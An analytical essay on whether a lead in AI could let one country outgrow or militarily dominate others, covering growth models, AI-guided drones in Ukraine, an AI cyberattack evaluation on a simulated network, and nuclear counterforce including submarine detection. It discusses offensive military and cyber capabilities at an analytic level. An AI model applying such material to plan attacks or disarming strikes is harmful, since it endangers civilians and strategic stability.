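The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that other countries would copy the leader. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and their systems would tell German workers how to build better robots in German factories. A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to forbid many of these sales, at the expense of its own companies. He thinks the most likely to do this are an American-led bloc that extends its export controls on chips, or a small group that has seized power in a coup. One reader replied to *Could one country outgrow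 the rest of the world?* that secrets would be much easier to keep once AI systems did the research, because no human employees could leak them.

Most economists expect far less. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that over ten years companies would find it profitable to use AI for only about 5% of the tasks in the economy and would save around 15% on each, for a total gain of less than 1%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his figures and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, or about 7% over the decade.

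Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, explain why even very capable AI might add little. An airline with free and perfect booking software still needs pilots and mechanics. They call such tasks weak links, because the scarcest one limits what the whole economy can produce. If AI became infinitely productive at some set of tasks and nothing else changed, then

new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

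Here s is the share of national output that now pays for those tasks, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is zero, nothing can make up for a missing task, and if it is one or more, infinite productivity in a single task would make total output infinite. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would add less than 1% to output. All the thinking work that people could do at a computer is perhaps a third of the economy, and automating it perfectly would add just under a fifth.

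In the running example, an advantage of 1.19 is too small to justify a cost of 2 when the chance of a contest is 10%, even if m is 3. But the result depends heavily on σ. If σ were 0.5, the gain would be 50%, and if it were 0.75, output would more than triple. The formula also leaves the remaining work unchanged, although some of the people AI had displaced could do more of it.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future course of automation. If it continues as it has in American business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Output then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

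They call their paper preliminary, and one of its main inputs, the past rate of automation, is shaky because they estimated it by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. If the true rate was half what ChatGPT reported, the historical gap between machines' and people's improvement, which drives the simulation, could be close to zero.

| Forecast | What it assumes | Output compared with a rival still growing at 2% |
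|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI profitably does about 5% of tasks within ten years | 1.01 times after ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | The same method with more favourable figures | 1.07 times after ten years |
| Jones and Tonetti, past pattern | Automation continues as in American business since 1950 | 1.13 times in 2060 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer pattern | All machines improve as fast as computers have | about 2.4 times in 2040 |
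| Davidson | AI and robots replace nearly all labour, and growth reaches 30% | 11 times after ten years |

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously each takes bottlenecks. Their forecasts are closer than they look, because Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth once machines can do everything. They disagree with Davidson mainly about how soon that will happen. The timing depends as much on robots as on language models, because machines that can only think leave a lot of work undone.

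Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring forward the dangers, since someone who breaks one link can damage the whole chain. An AI system that writes excellent software might add little to national output and still let its user disrupt another country's banks.

### What companies have done with AI so far

Companies that already use AI are giving it a larger role. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a survey of such companies worldwide that the consultancy Deloitte published the same year. They were moving AI from trials into general use, and almost a quarter were making at least moderate use of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The survey left out companies that do not use AI, so it does not measure how far the technology has spread through the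 economy.

Wider use is also weak evidence of higher productivity. Factories that used electric motors to turn their old shafts gained little from electricity. Profits are unreliable evidence too, because competition may force firms to pass the gains to customers as lower prices.

Software may give an early indication, because many people expect it to be one of the first industries that AI largely automates. But the amount of code could grow much faster than the amount of finished software. Suppose writing code were a third of the cost of producing software and σ were 0.5. In Jones and Tonetti's model, three times as much code would yield only about 29% more software. Infinitely fast coding would yield only 50% more, because somebody would still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it.

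The record of steam and electricity fits the modest forecasts better, but it does not refute Davidson's forecast of explosive growth. That forecast is about AI that can replace nearly all human labour, including manual work, and no such system exists. A factory owner in 1905 could have learned very little about the 1920s from that year's productivity figures. AI is also improving quickly, and better systems may take over testing and design as well as coding. If growth stayed near 2% for years after AI could do most office work, that would be much stronger evidence against an explosion.

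Early adopters also suffer harms that late ones may avoid. Jackson builds on Ding's comparison of AI competition to a sprint followed by a marathon. He argues that long-run success depends on the benefit left after accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that adopts later and manages the risks well could overtake the leader. In Deloitte's survey, only one in five companies had a mature system for overseeing autonomous agents. Jackson's scenarios are hypothetical, and nobody yet knows whether the harms will be large enough to change how countries rank.

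### Why a poorer state can stay independent

A state whose rival grows faster may still get richer, because it can sell to the rival and buy better and cheaper goods from it. Britain's share of world output has fallen far since 1870, yet its people are several times better off.

A state that is behind can also copy the leader. Japan, South Korea and China all grew faster than the United States for long periods by adopting methods developed elsewhere. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, argues that centralized economies do fairly well at catching up this way and worse at invention. A state that copies everything after a fixed delay stops falling further behind, because it is always where the leader was a few years before. If the leader grows at 3% a year and the follower is ten years behind, the leader's economy stays 1.34 times as large.

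At 30% growth, the same ten-year delay would leave the leader almost 14 times as large as the follower. The follower would have to cut the delay to about three years to keep the leader below 2.33 times its size. A pace of imitation that comfortably protects a state when growth is slow would therefore be far too slow at this rate.

A larger economy enables a state to build larger forces but doesn't guarantee that it will. By Maddison's estimates, China produced about a third of the world's output in 1820, roughly six times as much as Britain, but Britain won the Opium War of 1839–42. Most of China's output went to feeding its own people, and Britain had steamships and better guns.

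A poorer state can partly make up for its smaller economy by spending a larger share of its output on defence. If the richer state spends 3%, a state with half its output can match it by spending 6%. The Soviet economy was probably never much more than half the size of America's, but the Soviet Union kept up by spending perhaps 15% of output on its armed forces in the 1980s, when the United States spent about 6%. The cost contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. A state with a tenth of its rival's output would need to spend 30% to match the same 3%, which few countries have managed except during major wars. A rival growing at 7% a year would take 48 years to gain that much of a lead, and one growing at 30% would take less than ten.

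Converting factories to war production also takes time. Ding and Dafoe note that Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began, and that its factories were producing 30,000 a year by the end. That capacity was of little use in the first few months, when Germany came close to taking Paris. A richer rival is therefore most dangerous in a long war, or when it has already spent years turning its wealth into weapons.

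Some defences do not have to grow with the attacker's economy. South Korea's economy is now more than fifty times as large as North Korea's. The North remains independent because it has nuclear weapons, artillery within range of Seoul and an alliance with China, and because the South has little wish to fight it. The North's government pays for its forces by keeping its people extremely poor.

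## How large AI's military advantage has been so far

Estimates of AI's effect on economic growth are still mostly forecasts, but Russia and Ukraine have used AI weapons against each other since 2023. Their war is probably the best evidence of how much AI adds to an army's power. The evidence is hard to interpret because AI arrived at the front together with millions of cheap drones, and many of the published hit rates come from companies that sell the software.

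### What drones achieved without AI

Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence service, attributes 70 to 80% of casualties on both sides of the Ukraine war to drones, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). Ukrainian officials claim that drones accounted for 80% of the targets their forces destroyed in 2025, according to Osborne's *Ukraine Uses 80% Drones For Russian Target Strikes*.

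AI had very little to do with this at first. The most common weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft carrying explosives that a pilot steers through video goggles. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024 and began buying 10,000 with AI guidance, about 0.5% of that number, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study for which CSIS, an American research institute, interviewed dozens of officials and manufacturers. The number of drones mattered much more than AI. The Institute for the Study of War, another American research group, estimates that Ukraine produced almost 3 million FPV drones in 2025 and Russia about 2 million.

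Sensors and communications also deserve some of the credit. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, from the British defence institute RUSI, explains that drones, satellite links and networks of acoustic sensors make it hard for either army to surprise the other. Some of that equipment uses AI to process its data, but a soldier watching an ordinary video feed can also spot a column of tanks and call in artillery.

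Both sides have drones, so neither gains as much from them as one might expect from the casualty figures. The Latvian agency thinks drones have made a strategic breakthrough less likely.

### Hit rates with and without automatic guidance

At the front, AI mostly steers drones over the last stretch of their flight. The pilot flies the drone within sight of a target and marks the target on the screen. Software then follows the target's image and flies the drone into it, even if jamming or a hill cuts the radio link. According to CSIS's interviewees, this raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, so one or two drones can do what used to take eight or nine. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports a similar gain, from 20% to 80%, in preliminary figures from one brigade for a guidance module that costs about $70.

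A fourfold improvement is plausible for an average pilot but not for a good one. CSIS also found that highly skilled operators already hit 30 to 50% of the time, and a rate of 70 to 80% is about 1.4 to 2.7 times as high. Still, soldiers can learn to use the software in a day or less, which is extremely useful to an army short of trained people.

The hit rate also depends on which missions people count. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served in an FPV team in 2024 and 2025, wrote in War on the Rocks that 43% of his team's sorties hit their target, but only 20 to 30% if he included missions they had to abort. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that stopped them taking off, most could not see at night, and fog or snow grounded all of them. Guidance software doesn't fix these problems. If a drone with the software hits 80% of the time once it has locked on, but only half of all missions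 get that far, then 40% of all missions succeed. That is 1.3 to 2 times the rate Jajcay's team achieved without the software.

Many soldiers were unimpressed by AI drones in 2025. Developers claimed 80%, but a National Guard drone commander had mixed results, according to Euromaidan Press' summary of a *Forbes* report (2025). Another operator told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly. Ukrainian soldiers reported that the HX-2, a drone from the German company Helsing, often crashed soon after take-off and rarely hit anything. Helsing disputed this and told DW that its first results were encouraging.

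The software has improved since then. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer said that FPV cameras could not recognize a target 500 metres away. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry ran a trial in which each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls (Ministry of Defence, *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*). *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* reports that six of the seven companies passed by hitting the target at least twice in three attempts.

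Three attempts are too few to measure a hit rate, since a drone that hits half the time would pass half the time. But if all seven drones had a 50% hit rate, the chance of six or more passing would have been only about 6%, so the typical rate in the trial was probably above 50%. The published criteria do not mention jamming or enemy fire.

The ministry also says that hits with AI guidance rose tenfold between January and September, but it gives no starting number. This increase measures how widely soldiers use the software. UA.News' *The defense forces have struck more than 2 million enemy targets* (2026) lists verified drone strikes of all kinds, which rose from about 106,000 in January to 256,000 in September. AI guidance could account for that whole increase in strikes only if it already guided about 16% of hits in January. If it guided 2%, it accounts for roughly an eighth of the increase.

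### Jamming, cables and interceptors

Ukraine began working on automatic guidance largely because Russian jamming was bringing down its drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reports that both Ukraine and Russia were developing drones that could recognize images by mid-2023. Russia put the technology in its Lancet-3 later that year, but it was unreliable. One video shows a Lancet lock onto an armoured vehicle and then swerve into a pile of debris.

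In mid-2024 Russia scaled up its use of drones connected to their pilots by a thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers could not affect. This was much simpler than AI targeting, and Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that it worked far better. A year later Ukraine was still trying to match Russia's output of these drones. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* later reported that 32% of Ukraine's drones and 24% of Russia's used cables.

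| Step | Start | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian FPV drones with automatic guidance | Development under way by mid-2023 | Large-scale use during 2025 | About two years |
| Russia's Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on targets | First shown in June 2024 | Serial production in May 2025 | 11 months |
| Ukraine's response to Russian cable-guided drones | Russian use grew from mid-2024 | Still catching up in June 2025 | More than 11 months |
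| Ukraine's autonomous interceptor | Prototype | First combat successes by June 2026 | Under a year |

The interceptor is designed to destroy the Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone that Russia builds in large numbers. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* reports that the system automates 95% of the process, from launch to destruction, after an operator has chosen the target. Russia was already changing the Shahed by the time the system worked. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) describes jet-powered versions that fly at 500 to 600 kilometres an hour and attack drones that carry their own jammers.

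In the running example, where the chance of a serious contest is 10% over a decade, a lead of about a year is much too short to justify lasting changes to a country's institutions. Such a lead matters far more to a state already at war, because people die during that year.

Rivals can also obtain much of this technology cheaply. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) points out that Ukraine's military runs models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models on modest hardware. The software is harder to copy than the drone, however. *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* (Euromaidan Press) reports that Russian forces took apart one of Ukraine's most effective AI drones but did not get the software that guides it.

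### Effects on the front line

That drone, the Hornet, is probably the best candidate for an AI weapon that changed the course of the fighting. Swift Beat, a company owned by former Google head Eric Schmidt, makes it, and Ukraine uses it against supply convoys far behind the front. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 in three months, mostly with AI guidance. According to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a Russian channel that studies Ukrainian drones puts the Hornet's success rate above 80%. A Russian channel has little reason to exaggerate the success of a Ukrainian weapon, although it may want to alarm Russian commanders into building better defences.

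Outside observers can confirm much less. A French analyst, Clément Molin, has located more than 1,000 medium-range strikes since the start of 2026, according to Events in Ukraine. He can find only strikes that leave public evidence, so the real number is higher. Even if all 10,000 Hornets hit something, those hits would be only about 1.5% of Ukraine's verified drone strikes over those three months. That percentage may understate their importance, since destroying a truck full of ammunition may matter more than hitting several soldiers in a trench.

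Russia's advance has slowed since its 2025 peak of 450 to 550 square kilometres a month, and its casualties per square kilometre have risen 3.5-fold, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s advance in Ukraine slows as casualties per square kilometer rise 3.5-fold*. But the slowdown began in December, before the relentless attacks on convoys, which Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates to the spring. AI-guided FPV drones were in wide use before those attacks and may have contributed to the slowdown. Ukraine's larger supply of drones and its better methods for catching small groups of infiltrators may also have contributed, and the Kyiv Independent credits them with much of the change.

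### What an interception costs

A cost-exchange ratio compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other spends on stopping it. A common estimate for a propeller-driven Shahed is $35,000, which is within RUSI's range of $20,000 to $80,000 for long-range drones, as reported in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Shooting one down with a Patriot missile costs the defender about $4 million, or about 114 times what the attacker spends.

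Interceptor drones are far cheaper than missiles. Thumkar (2026), a blogger and a weak source, gives a rough price of $15,000 for one with AI guidance. Suppose, with invented hit rates, that half of the drones at that price hit under manual control and three-quarters hit with AI. Each kill then costs $30,000 under manual control and $20,000 with AI. Replacing the missile with a manually flown drone cuts the cost by a factor of 133, and adding AI cuts it by a further factor of 1.5. Crediting AI with the whole saving would greatly overstate its contribution.

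A defender can have a good exchange ratio without winning, because the attacker's aim is to destroy the target on the ground. Large power transformers cost from $2 million to $7.5 million in a US Department of Energy price survey. If a transformer costs $2 million, a Shahed attack covers its cost when 1.75% of the drones each destroy one. Ukraine stopped about 83% of Russian drones between 22 and 28 November 2026, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. If one in ten of the drones that got through had destroyed a $2 million transformer, Russia would have roughly broken even.

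Russia improved its side of this exchange by fitting some drones with jet engines. During that week Ukraine stopped 91% of the slower drones but only 77% of the jet-powered ones, so a jet was about two and a half times as likely to get through. Thumkar's interceptor has a top speed of 280 kilometres an hour, too slow to catch the jets in a chase. Ukraine relies heavily on fighter aircraft against them instead, according to UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*. The jets also cost Russia more, which partly offsets the benefit.

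### Choosing targets faster

The largest figures in this debate concern office work. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that an AI system had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, about 730 times the rate of analysts, who had previously found about 50 a year. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reported in 2024 that an American army corps using software called Maven could do with about 20 people what had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS reports a similar reduction in human labour, 99%, for Ukrainian systems that extract intelligence from sound and text.

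None of these figures is even a rough estimate of k. The American one comes from exercises and compares two periods about twenty years apart, between which communications and sensors also improved a great deal. An army can also lengthen its list of targets by lowering its standards. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that officers using another system, Lavender, sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking each person it marked as a militant, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military disputed that account.

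Even if all the targets are good, somebody still has to attack them. If finding and approving a target takes three hours and striking it takes another three, making the first step instant only doubles the pace. An air force that already has more targets than its aircraft can strike gains less than that.

Israel's war with Hamas lasted two years before the ceasefire of October 2025, and Hamas survived it. Israel was overwhelmingly stronger from the start, so using AI to find targets faster could hardly have decided who won, though it may well have increased the destruction.

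Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that American forces used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to support their operations against Iran in 2026. Officers evidently found it useful, but perhaps only for saving a few hours of paperwork. The number of targets struck would not show how much Claude helped either, because the United States and Israel also had better aircraft and intelligence than Iran. Israel had already bombed Iran for twelve days in June 2025 without losing a crewed aircraft. Estimating AI's contribution would require comparing similar staffs planning similar attacks with and without it, then finding out how many of the extra strikes mattered.

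### Attacks on computer networks

To test how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, the UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network and asked models to take it over, starting with no access. A complete attack has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model had averaged 16. Developers have released stronger models since, so these results are better treated as a minimum for what AI can now do.

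The institute acknowledged that nobody was defending the network, that it lacked much of the security software real companies use, and that the test didn't penalize models for setting off alarms. These omissions could make a great difference to an attack with so many steps. If defenders had a 5% chance of detecting and removing the intruder at each step, it would get through all 32 steps only 19% of the time, and a 30% success rate would fall to about 6%.

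An attacker can try again, and a criminal who can choose among a thousand companies may be content with a 6% success rate. But a government that wants to shut down a particular air-defence network on a particular night needs a far more reliable method.

Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said in April 2026 that it had fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. This helps most when an organization can update its software quickly. Power stations and railways often run old equipment that they cannot easily switch off for repairs, so an attacker may be able to exploit the same flaw for years. AI probably helps attackers more on some networks and defenders more on others.

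Breaking into a state's networks is also not enough to defeat it. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it disabled thousands of satellite modems, some of which the Ukrainian military used. Ukrainian commanders switched to other means of communication and kept fighting.

### What values of k this supports

The drone war in Ukraine allows a rough estimate of AI's advantage in one kind of fighting. If AI guidance made half of Ukraine's drones four times as likely to hit and the rest stayed the same, the average hit rate would rise by a factor of 2.5. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought that year, and projected "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power." That is much too high as a measure of AI's contribution, because any increase beyond 2.5-fold would have to come from having more drones.

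Drones cause about 80% of losses. If everything else an army does stays the same, its total firepower then rises by a factor of about 2.2. If AI guidance multiplies hit rates by only 1.5, which is nearer to what the more sceptical accounts suggest, total firepower rises by a factor of 1.2. So k is perhaps between 1.2 and 2.2 for an army that fights mainly with small drones against an enemy that has the same drones without AI. Under Lanchester's square law, that is equivalent to having 10 to 48% more soldiers.

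That range is below the 2.33 needed in the running example if m is 1, and extends above and below the 1.33 needed if m is 3. It also measures the gain from using AI, not from centralizing. Ukraine's advantage over Russia must be smaller than the estimate suggests, because Russia has AI-guided drones too.

There is no sensible estimate yet of AI's advantage in target selection or cyberattacks, because the published numbers are counts of staff, targets and completed steps, which don't show how many battles would turn out differently. There is also no sensible estimate for large swarms of drones that coordinate among themselves. The Institute for the Study of War described Russian tests in 2025 with groups of two to six drones, too few to show what hundreds could do.

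## Whether a lead in AI could become decisive

The advantage that AI guidance has given drones in Ukraine is too small to make any country with nuclear weapons give up its legislature. People who expect AI to overturn the balance of power are usually thinking of a much larger advantage. They think a country slightly ahead in AI will use it to build better AI, then use the better AI to invent weapons its rivals cannot counter.

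In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technology and other resources that would let a project dominate the world completely. He treated the project's willingness to do so as a separate matter. The AI policy researcher Govind Pimpale includes willingness in his definition in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. The leader must be able to stop every rival from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and must plausibly be willing to do so. Under this definition, a disease that killed 99% of humanity might give a terrorist group a decisive advantage, but it would be useless to a democracy.

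### The argument

The case that a small lead could become decisive has four steps.

1. AI takes over AI research. The statistician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines could design its own successor. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that companies would run millions of automated researchers and fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less.
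2. A lead of months turns into a large gap in capability. Bostrom thought this depended on how fast AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that took days, the leader would finish before the runner-up began. If it took years, several projects would probably go through it together.
3. The gap produces new weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe AI far beyond human ability as a way to speed up all later military innovation.
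4. The weapons defeat even states with nuclear arms. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this a "strategic monopoly". They distinguish it from "subnuclear dominance", in which the leader can subdue other countries but still has to fear nuclear retaliation.

Aschenbrenner compares a country with a lead of a year or so in such AI to the coalition that beat Iraq in 1991, whose equipment he puts twenty or thirty years ahead of Iraq's. If Biddle's simulations are right, this comparison overstates how much technology contributed to the victory. It is also weaker for a rival with nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not have.

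### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose one country is six months ahead when AI takes over the research, and AI progress then runs at ten times its normal pace, a multiple that *Superintelligence Strategy* also uses. In six months the leader makes five years of normal progress, while the rival only reaches the point where the leader started. Five years of normal progress is a large gap, since the best models in 2021 could complete a short piece of code and one in 2026 took over a simulated company network.

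The rival still reaches the same point six months later, and its research then speeds up too. If progress slows soon afterwards, the rival closes the gap. If progress continues at the faster pace, the leader stays six months ahead, which equals five years of progress at the normal pace.

Building a weapon takes time. Suppose the leader needs three years. After six months, the rival has AI as good as the leader's was at the start, and two and a half years to use it before the weapon is ready. If the rival's only answer is to build the same weapon, and it builds equally fast, the leader will have the weapon to itself for six months. But if a countermeasure takes a year to install, the rival will be safe eighteen months before the weapon exists.

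A lead is therefore decisive only if the side that holds it can build and use something before the other side copies or counters it. In the running example, a lead this short could justify matching a rival only if the rival was likely to attack before the lead ran out.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its technical staff thought Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company estimated that its overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two.

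People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, programmers from the original group were now about 18% faster with AI, though the margin of error included no change. The true speedup was probably larger, because many participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Models have improved since both reports, and neither experiment was about AI research.

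The gap between a fourfold gain for individuals and a much smaller gain for the company is unsurprising. If a researcher spends half their time on work that AI makes four times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes only 1.6 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if the work that AI cannot shorten is at most a tenth of the job. Some experiments run for weeks on scarce chips, and faster thinking would not shorten them. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale accepts that progress would at some point depend on how fast people could run experiments.

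AI is probably already speeding up AI research, but nobody has published evidence of a speedup close to tenfold. The speedup could grow quickly if AI learned to do most of the remaining work. A company that fully automated 80% of the work would go five times as fast, and raising that share to 90% would make it ten times as fast.

### How far behind the rivals are

Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months. The research group Epoch AI found the same average for the period since 2023, with the gap varying between about 4 and 14 months. In late 2025 it estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download, were about three months behind the best closed ones. At ten times the normal pace, a seven-month lead would equal nearly six years of progress, and a three-month lead two and a half years.

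Ideas spread quickly between AI companies. OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, about four months later. Pimpale attributes the small gaps partly to researchers who take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. He expects more secrecy once governments treat AI as a matter of national security, which could allow leads to grow.

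A rival can also train its own model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. Distillation is hard to stop because the rival can spread its questions over many accounts. Stealing the model itself would eliminate the lead in a day, but it would be harder because the files may run to several terabytes.

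A country that stole the leader's AI model would still need chips to run it. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a country's power will depend on how many capable AI systems it can run as well as on how good they are. A thief with a fifth of the leader's chips could run only a fifth as many automated researchers. So the gap between the best American and Chinese models may understate the American lead if the United States keeps a large advantage in chips.

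### How long the weapons would take

An AI system could design a drone swarm in an afternoon, but the leader in AI would still be a long way from having one. The political scientist James Fearon makes this point in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Somebody has to build the factories, and then a military has to reorganize itself around the weapon, which takes thousands of decisions by people who want different things.

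Pimpale gives rough estimates of building times. They already assume that AI does much of the design, engineering and software.

| System | Time to build |
|---|---|
| New satellites | At least one to two years |
| Network for tracking submarines | 2 to 4 years |
| Defence against a weakened nuclear retaliation | 3 to 5 years |
| New class of submarine | 5 to 7 years |
| Everything needed to disarm a nuclear rival | 2 to 5 years |

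These delays are one writer's guesses, but he is arguing that a disarming strike is feasible, so he has little reason to exaggerate them. All of them are longer than seven months. Pimpale answers that better AI would help the leader improve its AI faster, so its lead would grow while it built the factories. That is possible, but it means a seven-month lead is not enough by itself. The leader would have to stay well ahead for years or hide what it was doing.

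Software is an exception because it needs no factory. A country could use new AI to attack computer networks within weeks of training it. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to far outperform people in war. But he doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless, because states keep some of their most important systems physically disconnected from outside networks.

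Rivals may also attack the AI project before any weapon is ready. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this prospect Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and argues that it already deters any state from openly seeking dominance. Sabotage can be hard to spot because training runs fail for many reasons. In 2024 an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance apparently ruined his colleagues' runs for months. Pimpale thinks sustained cyberattacks could delay the leader by several months, which would use up much of a seven-month lead. Missiles could destroy data centres more thoroughly, but many American ones are near Washington, and early-warning systems could not tell such an attack from a nuclear strike on the government.

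### What it would take to disarm a nuclear state

To avoid retaliation from a state with a secure second strike, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of that state's nuclear weapons at once, stop the rest from being fired, or shoot them down. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the obstacle has been cost more than physics. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper, and that only the United States and China could take advantage of the lower costs.

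His evidence comes partly from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. Research and development takes 28 to 48% of their spending and administration another 21 to 22%, and most of both is office work. If AI made both free, the companies would still have to pay the other 31 to 51%, so their costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. For a tenfold reduction, the cost of making the rockets would also have to fall by about 70 to 80%. Pimpale thinks some of that cost could fall. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand, and much of the difference pays for design and testing. He admits that factories also depend on unwritten know-how, which AI may be slow to learn.

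Parts of the attack need no new AI. Land-based missiles take about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, but a submarine near the coast can fire on a flat path and hit inland targets in about ten. In that time the defender would have to detect the launch, warn its leaders, wait for their decision, send out the order and launch its own missiles. Pimpale doubts that leaders could manage this in less than 15 minutes. Killing the leaders might add about ten minutes to the response, but they are also the people with the authority to surrender.

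In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in known garrisons, and most countries keep most of their missile submarines in port. An attacker who struck by surprise would therefore have to find only the few submarines at sea. If the defender was already on alert, the attacker would have to find many more submarines, and the launchers too.

### Submarines

The United States has tracked missile submarines before. In the 1960s and 1970s Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the Americans had laid listening devices on the seabed. Later the submarines stayed near Soviet waters, and the Americans followed them with attack submarines and tapped Soviet naval cables. An admiral who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were."

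That ability seems to be gone. A retired American naval intelligence officer said in 2018 that in a crisis the United States could not be confident of finding even China's submarines, which are noisier than Russia's.

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think submarines will remain very hard to find. They told 80,000 Hours that radar hardly penetrates seawater, that sound bends and scatters in it, and that the oceans are getting noisier and submarines quieter. Nuclear submarines sometimes collide because neither crew knows the other is there.

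Pimpale agrees that no single sensor would work. Satellite radar can pick up a submarine's wake, but mainly when the submarine is shallow or moving fast. Lasers can detect one within about 200 metres of the surface, but not through cloud. A magnetic detector that China developed in 2017 may work from 6 kilometres away, but the magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so a detector would have to be a thousand times as sensitive to work from ten times as far. A detector with a 6-kilometre range covers about 113 square kilometres of sea, so covering the world's oceans would take some 3 million of them.

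Pimpale hopes AI could combine many weak signals and steer underwater drones that follow each submarine once somebody has found it. AI may be very good at combining signals. But the submarine's crew can go deeper or slow down, and its navy can play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. The navy can also route the submarine past friendly sensors that would reveal a drone following it.

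Both sides cite a 2025 study by the submarine expert Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain dependable for at least the next twenty years. Pimpale replies that Stefanick did not consider one side getting many years ahead through AI, but this reply is fair only if the lead lasts long enough to build the sensors.

### Mobile launchers and silos

Trucks carrying missiles are much easier to find. Satellite radar can already detect a moving truck, and crews can hide mainly because a satellite passes only about every half hour. The United States plans to start launching satellites for continuous coverage in 2028. AI could search the images far faster than people can, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that it is well suited to this task.

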